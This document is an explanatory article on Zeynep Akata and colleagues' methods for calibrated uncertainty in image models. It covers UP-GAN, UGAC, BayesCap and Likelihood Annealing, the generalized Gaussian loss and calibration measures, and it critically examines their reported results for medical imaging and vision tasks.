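# Zeynep Akata's research on calibrated uncertainty for frozen and vision-language models

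## Why a model should report its uncertainty, and how uncertainty is measured

In machine learning, uncertainty estimation means giving each prediction a number that indicates how far wrong it may be. Most neural networks that process images do not produce this number. For example, a network that turns a PET scan into a CT scan outputs only one brightness value for each pixel. Between 2021 and 2023, Uddeshya Upadhyay, Zeynep Akata and colleagues built several methods that provide these uncertainty estimates.

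Akata's research on uncertainty began with image translation, which produces one kind of image from another. *Uncertainty-Guided Progressive GANs for Medical Image Translation* (Upadhyay, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to predict their own error on medical scans. *BayesCap* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2022) added uncertainty estimates to a frozen model, meaning a trained network whose weights stay unchanged. *ProbVLM* (2023) did this for vision-language models such as CLIP, which map images and text into one shared space. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Akata co-authored, applied a method called BayesVLM to the same models. BayesCap, ProbVLM and BayesVLM are post-hoc methods, meaning they are applied after a model has been trained.

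Akata holds the chair of Interpretable and Reliable Machine Learning at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Since January 2024 she has also directed the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at the research centre Helmholtz Munich, as she explains in the centre's *Extending the Limits of Our Curiosity With the Help of Technological Tools*. She was a professor at the University of Tübingen from 2019 to 2023, according to TUM's *ZukunftsWissen Prize 2025 awarded to Zeynep Akata* (2025). Upadhyay received a doctorate from Tübingen in November 2023, with Akata as examiner. Before that, Upadhyay studied computer science and worked on uncertainty estimation at IIT Bombay.

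### From uncertainty to trust

A deterministic model returns one output for each input, and the output has the same form whether it is right or badly wrong. Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware Generalized Adaptive CycleGAN*, argued that such a model cannot give "trustable model outputs" in critical applications such as medical image analysis. For example, a generated scan can look sharp and anatomically plausible but still differ from what a real scan of the patient would show. In their paper on medical image translation, Upadhyay and colleagues warn that this leads to overconfidence or misinterpretation.

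In *BayesCap*, Upadhyay and colleagues write that well-calibrated uncertainty estimates can trigger expert intervention when a prediction is highly uncertain. Estimates are well calibrated when the stated uncertainty matches the actual error. A hospital could set an uncertainty threshold and send scans above it to a radiologist. Kendall and Gal had raised the idea earlier, in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). Their paper starts with the example of a fatal crash in 2016, in which the perception system of an assisted-driving car confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. They suggest that the car might have avoided the crash if the system had assigned high uncertainty to that error.

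The argument works only if the stated uncertainty rises where the error rises. Researchers can check this when they have the true image for comparison. Upadhyay, Chen and Akata report such a correlation and conclude that their uncertainty estimate is a good proxy for the model's reliability.

The correlation also has to hold for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, such as images from a new scanner or from a group of patients missing from the training set. Warnings are most useful for these inputs, but good calibration on familiar test images does not guarantee that the correlation will hold for them.

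For a warning to be useful, someone must also act differently because of it. The joint work has little evidence on this point. The experiments in the medical translation paper and in *BayesCap* compare images and uncertainty maps with reference images, and no clinician makes a decision in either. The abstract of Upadhyay's thesis, *Unveiling the Ace in the Hole* (2023), goes further and links better uncertainty estimates to better diagnostic and treatment decisions, and so to better outcomes for patients, though that last link is hoped for rather than measured.

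A number alone may not be enough. Fan (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that a single confidence score can seem opaque to clinicians. A surgeon may want to know whether the doubt comes from too few similar patients in the training data, an imaging artefact, or the model itself. Fan concludes that medical AI needs explanations to give the grounds for an output and uncertainty estimates to show how reliable it is, since neither provides both. The paper doesn't test this argument on clinicians, but it identifies the gap between the joint papers and what Akata says in public.

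### What Akata has said about trust

Speaking for herself, Akata ties trust mainly to understanding how a model decides. She explains this most fully in *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions* (Authaler, 2021), a profile from her Tübingen years. She distinguishes two types of explanation. Introspection looks inside the system, for instance with a map of the image regions that most influenced the output. Justification gives reasons a user can follow, such as that a bird is a cardinal because it is red with a red beak and a black face. She compares justification to "questioning a witness in court" to find out whether the witness is consistent. She also wants researchers to understand why a model succeeds or fails.

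Akata expressed similar views in later statements. In the 2024 interview with Helmholtz Munich, she said she hoped to make machine learning explainable so that users could access it more easily. In 2026 the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) released a short film about her work. According to the title of MCML's *Zeynep Akata* (2026), trust in AI depends on understanding what goes on behind the scenes. She compares a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to many tasks, to "a mirror to society" that gives a distorted image if it is itself distorted. According to MCML's summary, she argues that explainability should guide the development of models as well as their auditing, and that researchers should find and adjust the components responsible for flawed decisions.

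Akata has said little publicly about uncertainty estimates. Neither the 2021 portrait nor the 2024 interview discusses them, and MCML's summary of the film is about bias and explanation. Other researchers in the field have personally linked uncertainty estimates to trust. For example, Venkataramanan, who works on uncertainty in vision-language models, points out in the University of Jena's *greater trust in artificial intelligence* that AI predictions sound convincing even when they are wrong, and wants a model to indicate how reliable each answer is. Akata is the last author of the joint papers with Upadhyay, so their argument can fairly be attributed to her as a co-author, but it would be a stretch to present calibrated uncertainty as her personal account of what makes AI trustworthy.

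### Two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal separate uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as sensor noise or a patient moving in the scanner, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a photograph of a blank wall contains little information about depth, however many photographs a depth-estimation network has trained on. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's own parameters, and more data can reduce it. A network trained only on German streets will have more epistemic uncertainty on streets in India.

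To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, researchers give the network an extra output trained to predict the size of the network's error. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they often use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network many times, switching off a random set of units each time, and takes the variance of the outputs. Upadhyay, Chen and Akata add the two variances to get the total uncertainty.

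*BayesCap* focuses on aleatoric uncertainty, on the grounds that epistemic uncertainty matters mostly when data are scarce and vision datasets are usually large. Kendall and Gal make the same observation about large datasets, but they warn that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the training data. This limitation is a problem for the argument about trust, which depends on warnings about unfamiliar inputs. Medical datasets are also not always large. The 2021 medical paper models only aleatoric uncertainty, though its training set for the PET-to-CT task had 29 patients.

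### How a network learns to predict its own error

Nobody can label a training image with its correct uncertainty. Kendall and Gal explain why nobody has to. Suppose that for each pixel the network outputs a prediction ŷ and a variance σ², and treat the true value y as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. Maximum likelihood training then looks for the weights that make the observed true values as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising, summed over pixels,

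(ŷ − y)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term falls as σ² grows, so predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for a large error. The second term rises with σ², which keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. For a pixel with an error of 2, a variance of 4 gives a loss of 1.19, compared with 2.00 for a variance of 1 and 2.32 for a variance of 100.

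The network doesn't have the true value for a new image, so it has to infer the variance from the input. If many training pixels look alike to the network, the best variance it can output for them is their average squared error. In this way a network can learn to predict, for example, high variance for fine bone, which is hard to reconstruct, and low variance for uniform tissue, which is easy.

The method systematically underestimates uncertainty on new patients, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, point out that a large network overfits, so its errors are smaller on the training images than on new ones. The variance it learns matches the smaller errors.

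### The generalized Gaussian distribution

A Gaussian gives very little probability to large errors. Image errors often include a few enormous ones, from artefacts and outliers, and a single Gaussian error of that size can dominate the loss. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore use the generalized Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped family with a scale α and a shape β. The shape sets how heavy the tails are, that is, how much probability large errors get. The density of the true value y around the prediction ŷ is

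β / (2α Γ(1/β)) · exp(−(|ŷ − y| / α)^β)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers: Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers n. At β = 2 the distribution is a Gaussian, and at β = 1 it is a Laplace distribution, with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping a constant gives the loss for one pixel:

(|ŷ − y| / α)^β − log(β/α) + log Γ(1/β)

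The network now has three outputs per pixel, ŷ, α and β. Setting α and β to 1 everywhere turns the loss into the absolute error that many image networks use. Upadhyay and colleagues interpret this to mean that those networks implicitly assume the errors at all pixels follow one Laplace distribution of fixed width, so their output can't show that one region is more uncertain than another.

Once the network has produced α and β, the variance follows directly, with no need for repeated runs:

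σ² = α² Γ(3/β) / Γ(1/β)

With α = 1, the shape alone changes both the variance and the loss a great deal:

| β | Variance | Loss for an error of 0.1 | Loss for an error of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.5 | −0.11 | 99.88 |
| 1 (Laplace) | 2 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 1.01 | 3.86 |

A low shape parameter β gives the error distribution heavy tails, which lower the loss for a huge error and raise it for a small one, so the network gains from a low β only where huge errors occur. The variance is Γ(6)/Γ(2) = 120 at β = 0.5 but about 27 at β = 0.6, so an error of 0.1 in the predicted β can change the predicted variance more than fourfold. A model can therefore fit most of its errors well and still predict a variance that is far off.

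### Measuring calibration

Laves and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with the same stated variance, the average squared error equals that variance. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Denoising with Bayesian Deep Image Prior* (2020) gives an example in which every pixel in a batch has a stated uncertainty of 0.2, so the mean squared error should also be 0.2.

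The uncertainty calibration error (UCE) measures how far a model's predicted variances are from its squared errors. Predictions are grouped by predicted variance into bins of equal width. The UCE is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean squared error and its mean predicted variance, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. A lower UCE is better, and zero is perfect.

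Consider 100 pixels and two bins, one for variances from 0 to 0.5 and one for variances from 0.5 to 1. Eighty pixels have a stated variance of 0.1 and a mean squared error of 0.15. The other twenty have a stated variance of 0.6 and a mean squared error of 0.9. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.3, and

UCE = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10

This model underestimates its errors, but it does identify the twenty bad pixels. A second model could make the same predictions but assign every pixel a variance of 0.30, which is also the average squared error over all 100 pixels. Every pixel would then fall into one bin with a gap of zero, giving a perfect UCE of 0. But this model's warnings would be useless to a radiologist because they would be the same for every pixel.

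For this reason, *BayesCap* reports the correlation coefficient between error and uncertainty alongside the UCE. The constant variance has no correlation with the error. Correlation alone is also insufficient, because multiplying every variance in the first model by ten raises the UCE from 0.10 to 1.70 but leaves the correlation unchanged.

Calibration is easier to correct than the ranking of pixels by uncertainty. Laves and colleagues multiply all stated standard deviations by one factor, fitted on separate data. In the example, a factor of about 1.22 raises the variances from 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.15 and 0.9, and the UCE drops to zero with the bad pixels still marked. But a single factor cannot change the ranking, so it cannot correct a model that ranks pixels wrongly. Laves and colleagues also caution that a flexible enough correction model can always recalibrate, even when the original uncertainties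 are unrelated to the real ones.

*Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) notes that the UCE uses squared errors and does not normalise by the variance in each bin, which makes it more susceptible to outliers than a related measure, the ENCE. The UCE also depends on the units, so storing the same image with brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies it by about 65,000. UCEs of 0.03 on one task and 0.01 on another therefore do not show which model is better calibrated.

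The averaging may matter more in medicine. Suppose a model misses a small lesion covering 20 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, with a squared error of 1 at each of those pixels, and predicts a low variance there. Because the UCE averages over all 65,536 pixels, those 20 can change it by only about 0.0003.

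## Medical image translation with networks trained to predict their own error

In 2021, Upadhyay and colleagues introduced UP-GAN (Uncertainty-Guided Progressive GAN) for medical image translation. It predicts an uncertainty map for each scan it generates. A radiologist can use the map to see which parts of the scan are doubtful, and a second network uses it to refine those parts.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks that train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. The generator's adversarial loss falls when the discriminator classifies a generated image as real, which favours sharp, realistic detail. Realistic detail can still be wrong, so UP-GAN's generators also train on the generalized Gaussian loss, which compares each pixel with the true image. Upadhyay and colleagues give this loss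 a weight of 1 and the adversarial loss a weight of 0.001.

### Uncertainty maps as attention

UP-GAN chains several GANs, three in the version that Upadhyay and colleagues illustrate. For PET-to-CT translation, the first generator receives the PET scan and outputs a CT image ŷ, along with α and β for every pixel. These give a standard deviation σ for each pixel. Dividing σ by its sum over the whole image produces weights that add up to 1, and the weights then multiply the image pixel by pixel:

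f = ŷ · σ / Σσ

The second generator receives f and the original PET scan and outputs a new CT image with its own α and β. The third generator does the same with the second generator's output.

Upadhyay and colleagues call the uncertainty map an attention map because it highlights some regions of the next input. For example, if four pixels each have a brightness of 0.8 and their standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the first three enter the second generator as 0.08 and the fourth as 0.56.

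This scheme can hide uncertainty in dark pixels. If the fourth pixel had a brightness of 0.1, its input value would be 0.07, close to those of its neighbours, although it is seven times as uncertain. The second generator doesn't receive ŷ or σ separately, so it can only use the PET scan to distinguish a dark pixel from a confident prediction. The design therefore encourages refinement of uncertain regions but doesn't guarantee it.

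Upadhyay and colleagues first train the first GAN alone, then freeze its generator and train the second GAN on its outputs, and so on to the end of the chain. They use this order so that later generators don't learn from the meaningless uncertainty maps of an untrained network. Finally, the researchers unfreeze all the networks and train them together on the combined losses of every stage, with the initial learning rate cut from 0.002 to 0.0005.

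### Results on three tasks

The first task has a practical use in PET scanning. The body absorbs some of the radiation that a PET scanner measures, and correcting for this requires a density map, which usually comes from a CT scan. Combined PET/MRI scanners have no CT, but a generated CT image could provide the map. Upadhyay and colleagues used head scans of 49 patients, with 29 for training, 5 for validation and 15 for testing.

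The other two tasks use MRI scans from the public IXI dataset. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, from which software computes the image, and recording fewer of them shortens the scan. For the reconstruction task, Upadhyay and colleagues used scans from 500 patients, 200 of them for training. They kept only the central 8% of the measurements and trained the network to produce the image that the full measurements would have given. For motion correction, they simulated the artefacts that a moving patient causes and trained the network to remove them.

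They scored the images with three measures. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic measure based on the mean squared error, and higher is better. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average difference in brightness, so lower is better. The strongest competing method was MedGAN, which also refines images progressively but needs a separately trained network to extract features.

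| Task | Method | SSIM | PSNR | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PET to CT | MedGAN | 0.90 | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| | UP-GAN | 0.95 | 28.9 | 24.7 |
| | UP-GAN without guidance | 0.87 | 25.4 | 40.7 |
| MRI reconstruction | MedGAN | 0.94 | 29.7 | 24.2 |
| | UP-GAN | 0.97 | 29.4 | 24.1 |
| | UP-GAN without guidance | 0.93 | 27.3 | 38.7 |
| MRI motion correction | MedGAN | 0.95 | 30.8 | 23.6 |
| | UP-GAN | 0.96 | 32.1 | 22.8 |
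| | UP-GAN without guidance | 0.92 | 26.2 | 35.1 |

The gain is clearest for PET to CT, where UP-GAN's absolute error is 30% lower than MedGAN's. On MRI reconstruction, UP-GAN has a higher SSIM than MedGAN but a lower PSNR, and their absolute errors are almost equal. Upadhyay and colleagues nevertheless write that their method outperforms the others on all the tasks. Their significance tests, with p-values from 0.016 to 0.036, cover only SSIM. They also don't state whether they used patients or individual slices as the samples in these tests, which matters because slices from one patient resemble each other.

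Removing the uncertainty guidance made the images worse on every measure, which supports the idea that the map directs the later networks to the right places. But the version without guidance is a surprisingly weak comparison, because on PET to CT it scored below pix2pix, a standard single-stage GAN that reached an SSIM of 0.89 and a PSNR of 26.0. Some of the drop may come from the chain training badly without the map, in which case the guidance improves the images by less than the difference in the table.

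Upadhyay and colleagues also trained the PET-to-CT models on fewer patients. With 15 patients, UP-GAN reached an SSIM of 0.78 and MedGAN 0.26. With 25 patients, the scores were 0.90 and 0.83. UP-GAN still led with five patients, but its SSIM of 0.29 is too low for clinical use. UP-GAN's lead was therefore largest with an intermediate amount of data, which is common in medical imaging.

In the same experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues observed higher uncertainty values when they trained on fewer patients. They describe this uncertainty as aleatoric, but aleatoric uncertainty should not depend on the amount of training data. The network probably learns the size of its errors whatever their cause, including errors that come from having seen too few patients. This is useful for guiding refinement, but a reader can't tell from the map whether the scan is ambiguous or the network was trained on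 too few patients.

### Good images and good uncertainty

SSIM, PSNR and MAE score the generated image and do not compare the predicted uncertainty with the actual error. Upadhyay and colleagues report no calibration measure for UP-GAN, and their evidence on the uncertainty itself is visual. In an example patient, the uncertainty map is brightest around fine bone in the nasal cavity and inner ear, and both the error and the uncertainty fall from one stage to the next. UP-GAN's results show that the map helps the next network, but it could do so even if every predicted variance were ten times too large, because the normalisation removes any common factor.

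Later work has the same gap. *Uncertainty-guided Generation of Dark-field Radiographs* (Felsner, Bast and colleagues, 2026) used UP-GAN to turn ordinary chest X-rays into dark-field images, which show how the tiny air sacs of the lung scatter X-rays. It also added Monte Carlo dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty. With data from 269 patients, SSIM rose from 0.38 after the first stage to 0.47 and then 0.52, while the mean squared error fell only from 0.0131 to 0.0123.

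Felsner and colleagues then ran the model on X-rays from another dataset. Both kinds of uncertainty rose for one patient whose generated image had artefacts in the left lung, and both also reflected the cables and pacemaker in another patient's X-ray. The researchers call this behaviour well calibrated. This is encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, but they show only three patients and report no calibration measure. The second dataset also has no real dark-field images to compare with the output.

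In *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*, Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether uncertainty reveals wrong anatomy. Their model generated contrast-enhanced CT scans of the aorta from scans without contrast agent, and outlined the channel through which the blood flows. They compared this outline with one drawn by experts. They tested six ways of estimating uncertainty on 1,316 slices from 20 patients, and on 61 further cases from hospitals in five countries.

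Uncertainty reliably flagged severe failures and helped to detect stents, which were absent from the training data, but it did not distinguish well between images that were already good. High uncertainty is therefore a reason for a hospital to reject a scan, but low uncertainty is weak evidence that small structures are correct. These results are only indirect evidence about UP-GAN, because its network outputs its own variance and none of the six methods tested works that way. Monte Carlo dropout was among the best of the six, which supports the addition that Felsner and colleagues made.

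### Training without matched pairs

UP-GAN needs paired images of the same patient in the same position, which are often unavailable. For example, T1 and T2 scans are two types of MRI that show tissue with different contrast, and many patients have only one of them. Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021) describe UGAC, a method for unpaired images, in *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*. UP-GAN takes its generalized Gaussian loss from an early version of UGAC.

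UGAC builds on cycle consistency, the idea behind the earlier method CycleGAN. One generator turns a T1 scan into a T2 scan, and a second generator turns the result back into a T1 scan. The training loss penalises differences between the returned scan and the original, so training doesn't require a real T2 scan of the same patient. A discriminator checks that the intermediate image looks like a real T2 scan. The same procedure also runs from T2 to T1 and back.

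CycleGAN measures the difference as the absolute error at each pixel. UGAC replaces this with the generalized Gaussian loss, and each generator outputs α and β along with its image.

The uncertainty estimate has a weaker basis here than in UP-GAN. UGAC's networks are trained only on the error of the round trip, because the true translation is unknown. If the first generator consistently draws a structure too bright and the second corrects this on the way back, the round trip is almost perfect, and the predicted uncertainty can be low where the translation is wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues could check for this on IXI, which has both types of scan. They report a correlation between uncertainty and error on these scans, but show it only in a scatter plot, without a coefficient. Each point is an average over a whole image, so the plot doesn't show whether uncertainty is high in the parts of an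 image where the error is high.

Most of the experiments test robustness. Upadhyay and colleagues trained the networks on clean images and tested them on images with three kinds of noise, one of which replaced up to 45% of the pixels with random colours. Their main score is the average SSIM between a network's output for a noisy image and its output for the clean version. With Gaussian noise, UGAC scored 0.78 on street scenes, while a CycleGAN variant designed to resist noise scored 0.60. The two networks' scores were 0.82 and 0.68 on maps, 0.77 and 0.68 on building facades, and 0.87 and 0.77 on MRI.

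This score measures only how stable the output is, not whether it is correct. A network that ignored its input and always produced the same image would get a perfect 1. A second test on the street scenes is more informative because it compares the output with the truth. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the overlap between generated and true label maps fell from about 0.24 to 0.20 for UGAC, and from about 0.24 to 0.05 for CycleGAN. UGAC's accuracy is therefore more robust to noise, though 0.24 is a low score to begin with.

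Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the robustness to heavy-tailed distributions, which tolerate large errors. A comparison in the early version of the work, *Uncertainty-aware Generalized Adaptive CycleGAN*, only partly supports this. They trained the same network with a fixed Laplace distribution and with a learned generalized Gaussian. The learned distribution raised SSIM from 0.79 to 0.89 on clean MRI scans, but only from 0.55 to 0.58 at the highest noise level. If tolerance of outliers were the main benefit, the gain should grow with the noise.

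Another possible reason for the gain is that a small predicted α increases the penalty for errors relative to the adversarial loss. The fixed version sets α to 1, which is very wide for images with brightness between 0 and 1, so errors may count too little when its generators are trained. The results on photographs fit the heavy-tail explanation better, because the learned distribution was slightly worse than the fixed one at the noise level used in training (0.83 against 0.84) but better at the highest level (0.72 against 0.69).

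The earlier version also tests UGAC on patients unlike those in its training data. After training on people under 45, UGAC reached an SSIM of 0.83 on people aged 45 and over, compared with 0.71 for the best rival. After training on people under 68 kg, it reached 0.85 on heavier people, compared with 0.74. These scores again measure image quality. Whether the uncertainty rises for the older or heavier patients matters more for the argument about trust, and the experiment doesn't measure this. In the later version, Upadhyay and colleagues leave to future work how uncertainty maps behave under shifts stronger than noise.

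### Faster training and better calibration

Upadhyay, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood Annealing*, directly addressed both calibration and slow training. They used a Gaussian instead of a generalized Gaussian. The Gaussian loss changes very little early in training, when the errors and predicted variances are both large, so they added two terms to it. One penalises the squared error, and the other penalises any gap between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the actual error. Both terms start with a weight of 100, which decays towards zero, so training ends on the ordinary loss. The method converged 1.5 to 6 times faster than existing approaches. On T1-to-T2 translation, it lowered the uncertainty calibration error (UCE) from 1.673 with the ordinary loss to 0.098, and raised the correlation between uncertainty and error from 0.134 to 0.432. The improvement in correlation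 matters because rescaling the variances could not have produced it. The weights need to decay. In a test on image enlargement with only the second term, a constant weight of 100 gave a UCE of 3.733, while a decaying weight gave 0.152.

UP-GAN, UGAC and Likelihood Annealing each add outputs to the network and change its loss, so the owner of a finished model has to retrain it to get uncertainty estimates. Retraining requires the original training data, which a hospital that bought the model may not have. It also takes a lot of computing. UP-GAN and UGAC train for up to 1,000 passes through the data, and Likelihood Annealing still needed about 4,000 on image enlargement. Because retraining changes the images the model produces, earlier tests of their quality no longer apply.

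## BayesCap: adding uncertainty to a frozen image model

Upadhyay and colleagues presented BayesCap at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022. It avoids this retraining by leaving the finished model unchanged and training a second network on the model's output images.

### How the second network works

The frozen model turns an input, such as a T1 scan, into an image ŷ. BayesCap receives only ŷ. It outputs a copy of this image, ỹ, along with the scale α and shape β of a generalized Gaussian for every pixel. The user keeps the original ŷ and calculates each pixel's variance from α and β.

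Training still requires true images y for comparison. The loss for one pixel is

λ(ỹ − ŷ)² + (|ỹ − y| / α)^β − log(β/α) + log Γ(1/β)

The first term, the identity term, penalises any difference between the copy and the frozen model's image. The other terms make up the generalized Gaussian loss, which compares the copy with the true image.

The variance therefore describes the copy's error, and it applies to the frozen model's image only if the copy's output is nearly identical to it. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.5, the frozen model outputs 0.7 and the copy outputs 0.55. The squared error is 0.04 for the frozen model and 0.0025 for the copy, so a variance that fits the copy would be 16 times too small for the image the user sees.

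The weight λ starts at 10 and decays exponentially during training, so BayesCap first learns to copy ŷ and then fits α and β through the likelihood terms. If λ stayed very high, those terms would have little effect and the network would estimate α and β badly. But a low λ lets the likelihood terms pull the copy away from ŷ towards the true image.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the identity term by removing it. On BSD100, a set of 100 photographs, the UCE rose from 0.028 to 0.34, and the correlation between error and uncertainty fell from 0.45 to 0.23. So the term matters when the likelihood depends on the copy. They did not try putting ŷ directly into the likelihood, which would be simpler and make the copy unnecessary.

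In a second test, they added noise to the inputs of a trained BayesCap. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 lowered SSIM from 0.847 to 0.204 and raised the UCE from 0.014 to 0.059. They attribute the worse calibration to BayesCap copying the frozen model's output less faithfully. But the starting SSIM of 0.8472 equals the frozen model's score against the true images, so SSIM here seems to reflect the quality of the whole result, not only the faithfulness of the copy. Noise also makes the input unfamiliar, and the test can't separate these causes. The UCE may have risen simply because the predicted variance did not keep up with the error.

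"BayesCap" is short for "Bayesian identity cap", but the method is Bayesian only in a loose sense. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas BayesCap has one fixed set of weights and learns a distribution over its outputs by maximum likelihood, so it has no mechanism for estimating epistemic uncertainty.

### Results on four tasks

Upadhyay and colleagues added BayesCap to four frozen models. SRGAN enlarges photographs fourfold (super-resolution), DeblurGANv2 removes motion blur, DeepFillv2 fills in missing regions (inpainting), and a U-Net translates T1 MRI scans into T2 scans.

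The paper compares BayesCap with six other methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Four use test-time augmentation, which feeds the model several altered versions of an input and takes the variance of the outputs. One adds pixel noise, one makes geometric changes, one changes blur and colour, and one combines all of these. The other two methods apply dropout before the final layer, one with augmentation and one without. The paper also compares BayesCap with a model trained from scratch using the Gaussian loss of Kendall and Gal.

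| Task | Measure | BayesCap | From scratch | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution (Set5) | UCE | 0.014 | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| | Correlation | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Deblurring | UCE | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| | Correlation | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Inpainting | UCE | 0.011 | 0.059 | 0.63 |
| | Correlation | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| T1 to T2 MRI | UCE | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.38 |
| | Correlation | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

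BayesCap scores best on every line. The models trained from scratch also produce worse images. In deblurring, for example, their PSNR is 26.2, compared with 29.6 for the frozen model. This supports the main practical argument for BayesCap, that the owner of a good model can add uncertainty estimates without giving it up.

The margin is narrow for MRI, the only medical task. Upadhyay and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the difference between a UCE of 0.029 and 0.036 could partly be chance. Image quality is almost the same, with a PSNR of 25.7 for the frozen model and 25.5 for the model trained from scratch. A hospital would gain mainly by not having to retrain its model.

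The high correlation for inpainting may be easier to achieve than it looks. The model reproduces the photograph perfectly outside the missing region, so an uncertainty map that only located the filled-in region would already correlate with the error. For deblurring, the six other methods have the same correlations, to two decimals, as they do for super-resolution on Set5. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one of the two sets of numbers is probably a copying error.

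### Rescaling and the choice of distribution

The large gaps in UCE between BayesCap and the six other methods come mostly from the scale of the predicted variances. Upadhyay and colleagues observe that combined augmentation gives very high uncertainty at every pixel. Multiplying the variances by a single correction factor close to zero would bring any method's UCE down to roughly its mean squared error, which is far below 0.33 here. The low correlations are better evidence against augmentation and dropout, because rescaling doesn't change them.

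By the same reasoning, a map with zero variance everywhere might have a lower UCE than BayesCap. Its UCE would equal the mean squared error. For SRGAN on Set5, a PSNR of 29.4 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.001 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, well below BayesCap's UCE of 0.014. Upadhyay and colleagues don't state the brightness scale behind their UCE, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

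The main comparisons use unrescaled variances. In the supplement, Upadhyay and colleagues write that the other models remain worse after rescaling, but they give numbers only for the model trained from scratch. On BSD100, that model's UCE fell from 0.057 to 0.036, still above BayesCap's 0.028. Its correlation also rose from 0.31 to 0.41, which rescaling cannot cause, so something else must have changed between the two measurements.

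The supplement also includes a version trained from scratch with a generalized Gaussian instead of the Gaussian. Its UCE on BSD100 was 0.033, which closes more than four fifths of the gap between the Gaussian version and BayesCap. Most of BayesCap's UCE advantage on these photographs may therefore come from the generalized Gaussian rather than the frozen model.

An independent experiment found that BayesCap can be better calibrated with a simpler distribution than the generalized Gaussian. Yu, Franchi and colleagues (2023), in *Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression*, retrained BayesCap on SRGAN with the original settings, then tried simpler distributions. With the generalized Gaussian, the UCE was lower than first reported, at 0.0088 on Set5 and 0.0124 on BSD100. But on BSD100, a Gaussian lowered it further to 0.0071, and a Laplace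 distribution lowered it to 0.0033. One possible reason is that the generalized Gaussian's variance is sensitive to errors in the predicted shape parameter β, while the Gaussian and Laplace distributions have fixed shapes.

Yu and colleagues also corrupted the low-resolution inputs in 18 ways, including blur, fog and compression. BayesCap's UCE on Set5 rose from 0.0088 to 0.0186 at the mildest of five levels and to 0.0525 at the strongest. The Laplace version lost most of its advantage, with a UCE of 0.0389 at the fourth level against BayesCap's 0.0434. Neither version was as well calibrated on corrupted photographs as on clean ones.

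### Training and running costs

On all four tasks, BayesCap trained 3 to 5 times faster than a model trained from scratch. Upadhyay and colleagues say this is because copying an image is easier than learning the original task. *Unifying Heterogeneous Degradations* (2026), a later paper on image restoration, included BayesCap as one of three ways to estimate uncertainty. The ratio there was similar, with 600,000 training steps for the restoration network and 100,000 for BayesCap.

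BayesCap also needs less data. With half of the training set for super-resolution, its SSIM was 33% higher than the SSIM of the model trained from scratch. This comparison favours BayesCap because its frozen model had already learned the task. It is still relevant to a hospital that has bought a model and has only a few matched scans of its own.

The second network adds little delay at run time. Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025), in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, measured about 9 milliseconds per image for a depth model with BayesCap and 6 for the model alone. With dropout added, the finished model took 53 milliseconds per image because it required eight extra runs.

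### Unfamiliar roads

Upadhyay and colleagues also tested whether BayesCap could detect out-of-distribution inputs. They added it to Monodepth2, a network that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph. Monodepth2 had been trained on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes from Germany. The predicted uncertainty, averaged over each image, was higher for Indian roads than for KITTI, and higher still for Places365, a collection of general scenes mostly unrelated to driving.

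They measured detection with the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. BayesCap reached 0.96. Two alternatives scored each image by how far its features were from the KITTI average, and they reached 0.82 with features from Monodepth2 and 0.72 with features from a separate autoencoder.

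The AUROC of 0.96 covers Indian roads and unrelated scenes together. A combined AUROC is the average of the separate ones, weighted by the number of unfamiliar images in each group. If unrelated scenes made up 90% of these images and BayesCap detected them perfectly, an AUROC of only 0.60 on Indian roads would still give 0.96 overall. Upadhyay and colleagues report neither the proportions nor separate scores. Indian roads are the more important case for a driving system, which is unlikely to encounter unrelated scenes such as bathrooms.

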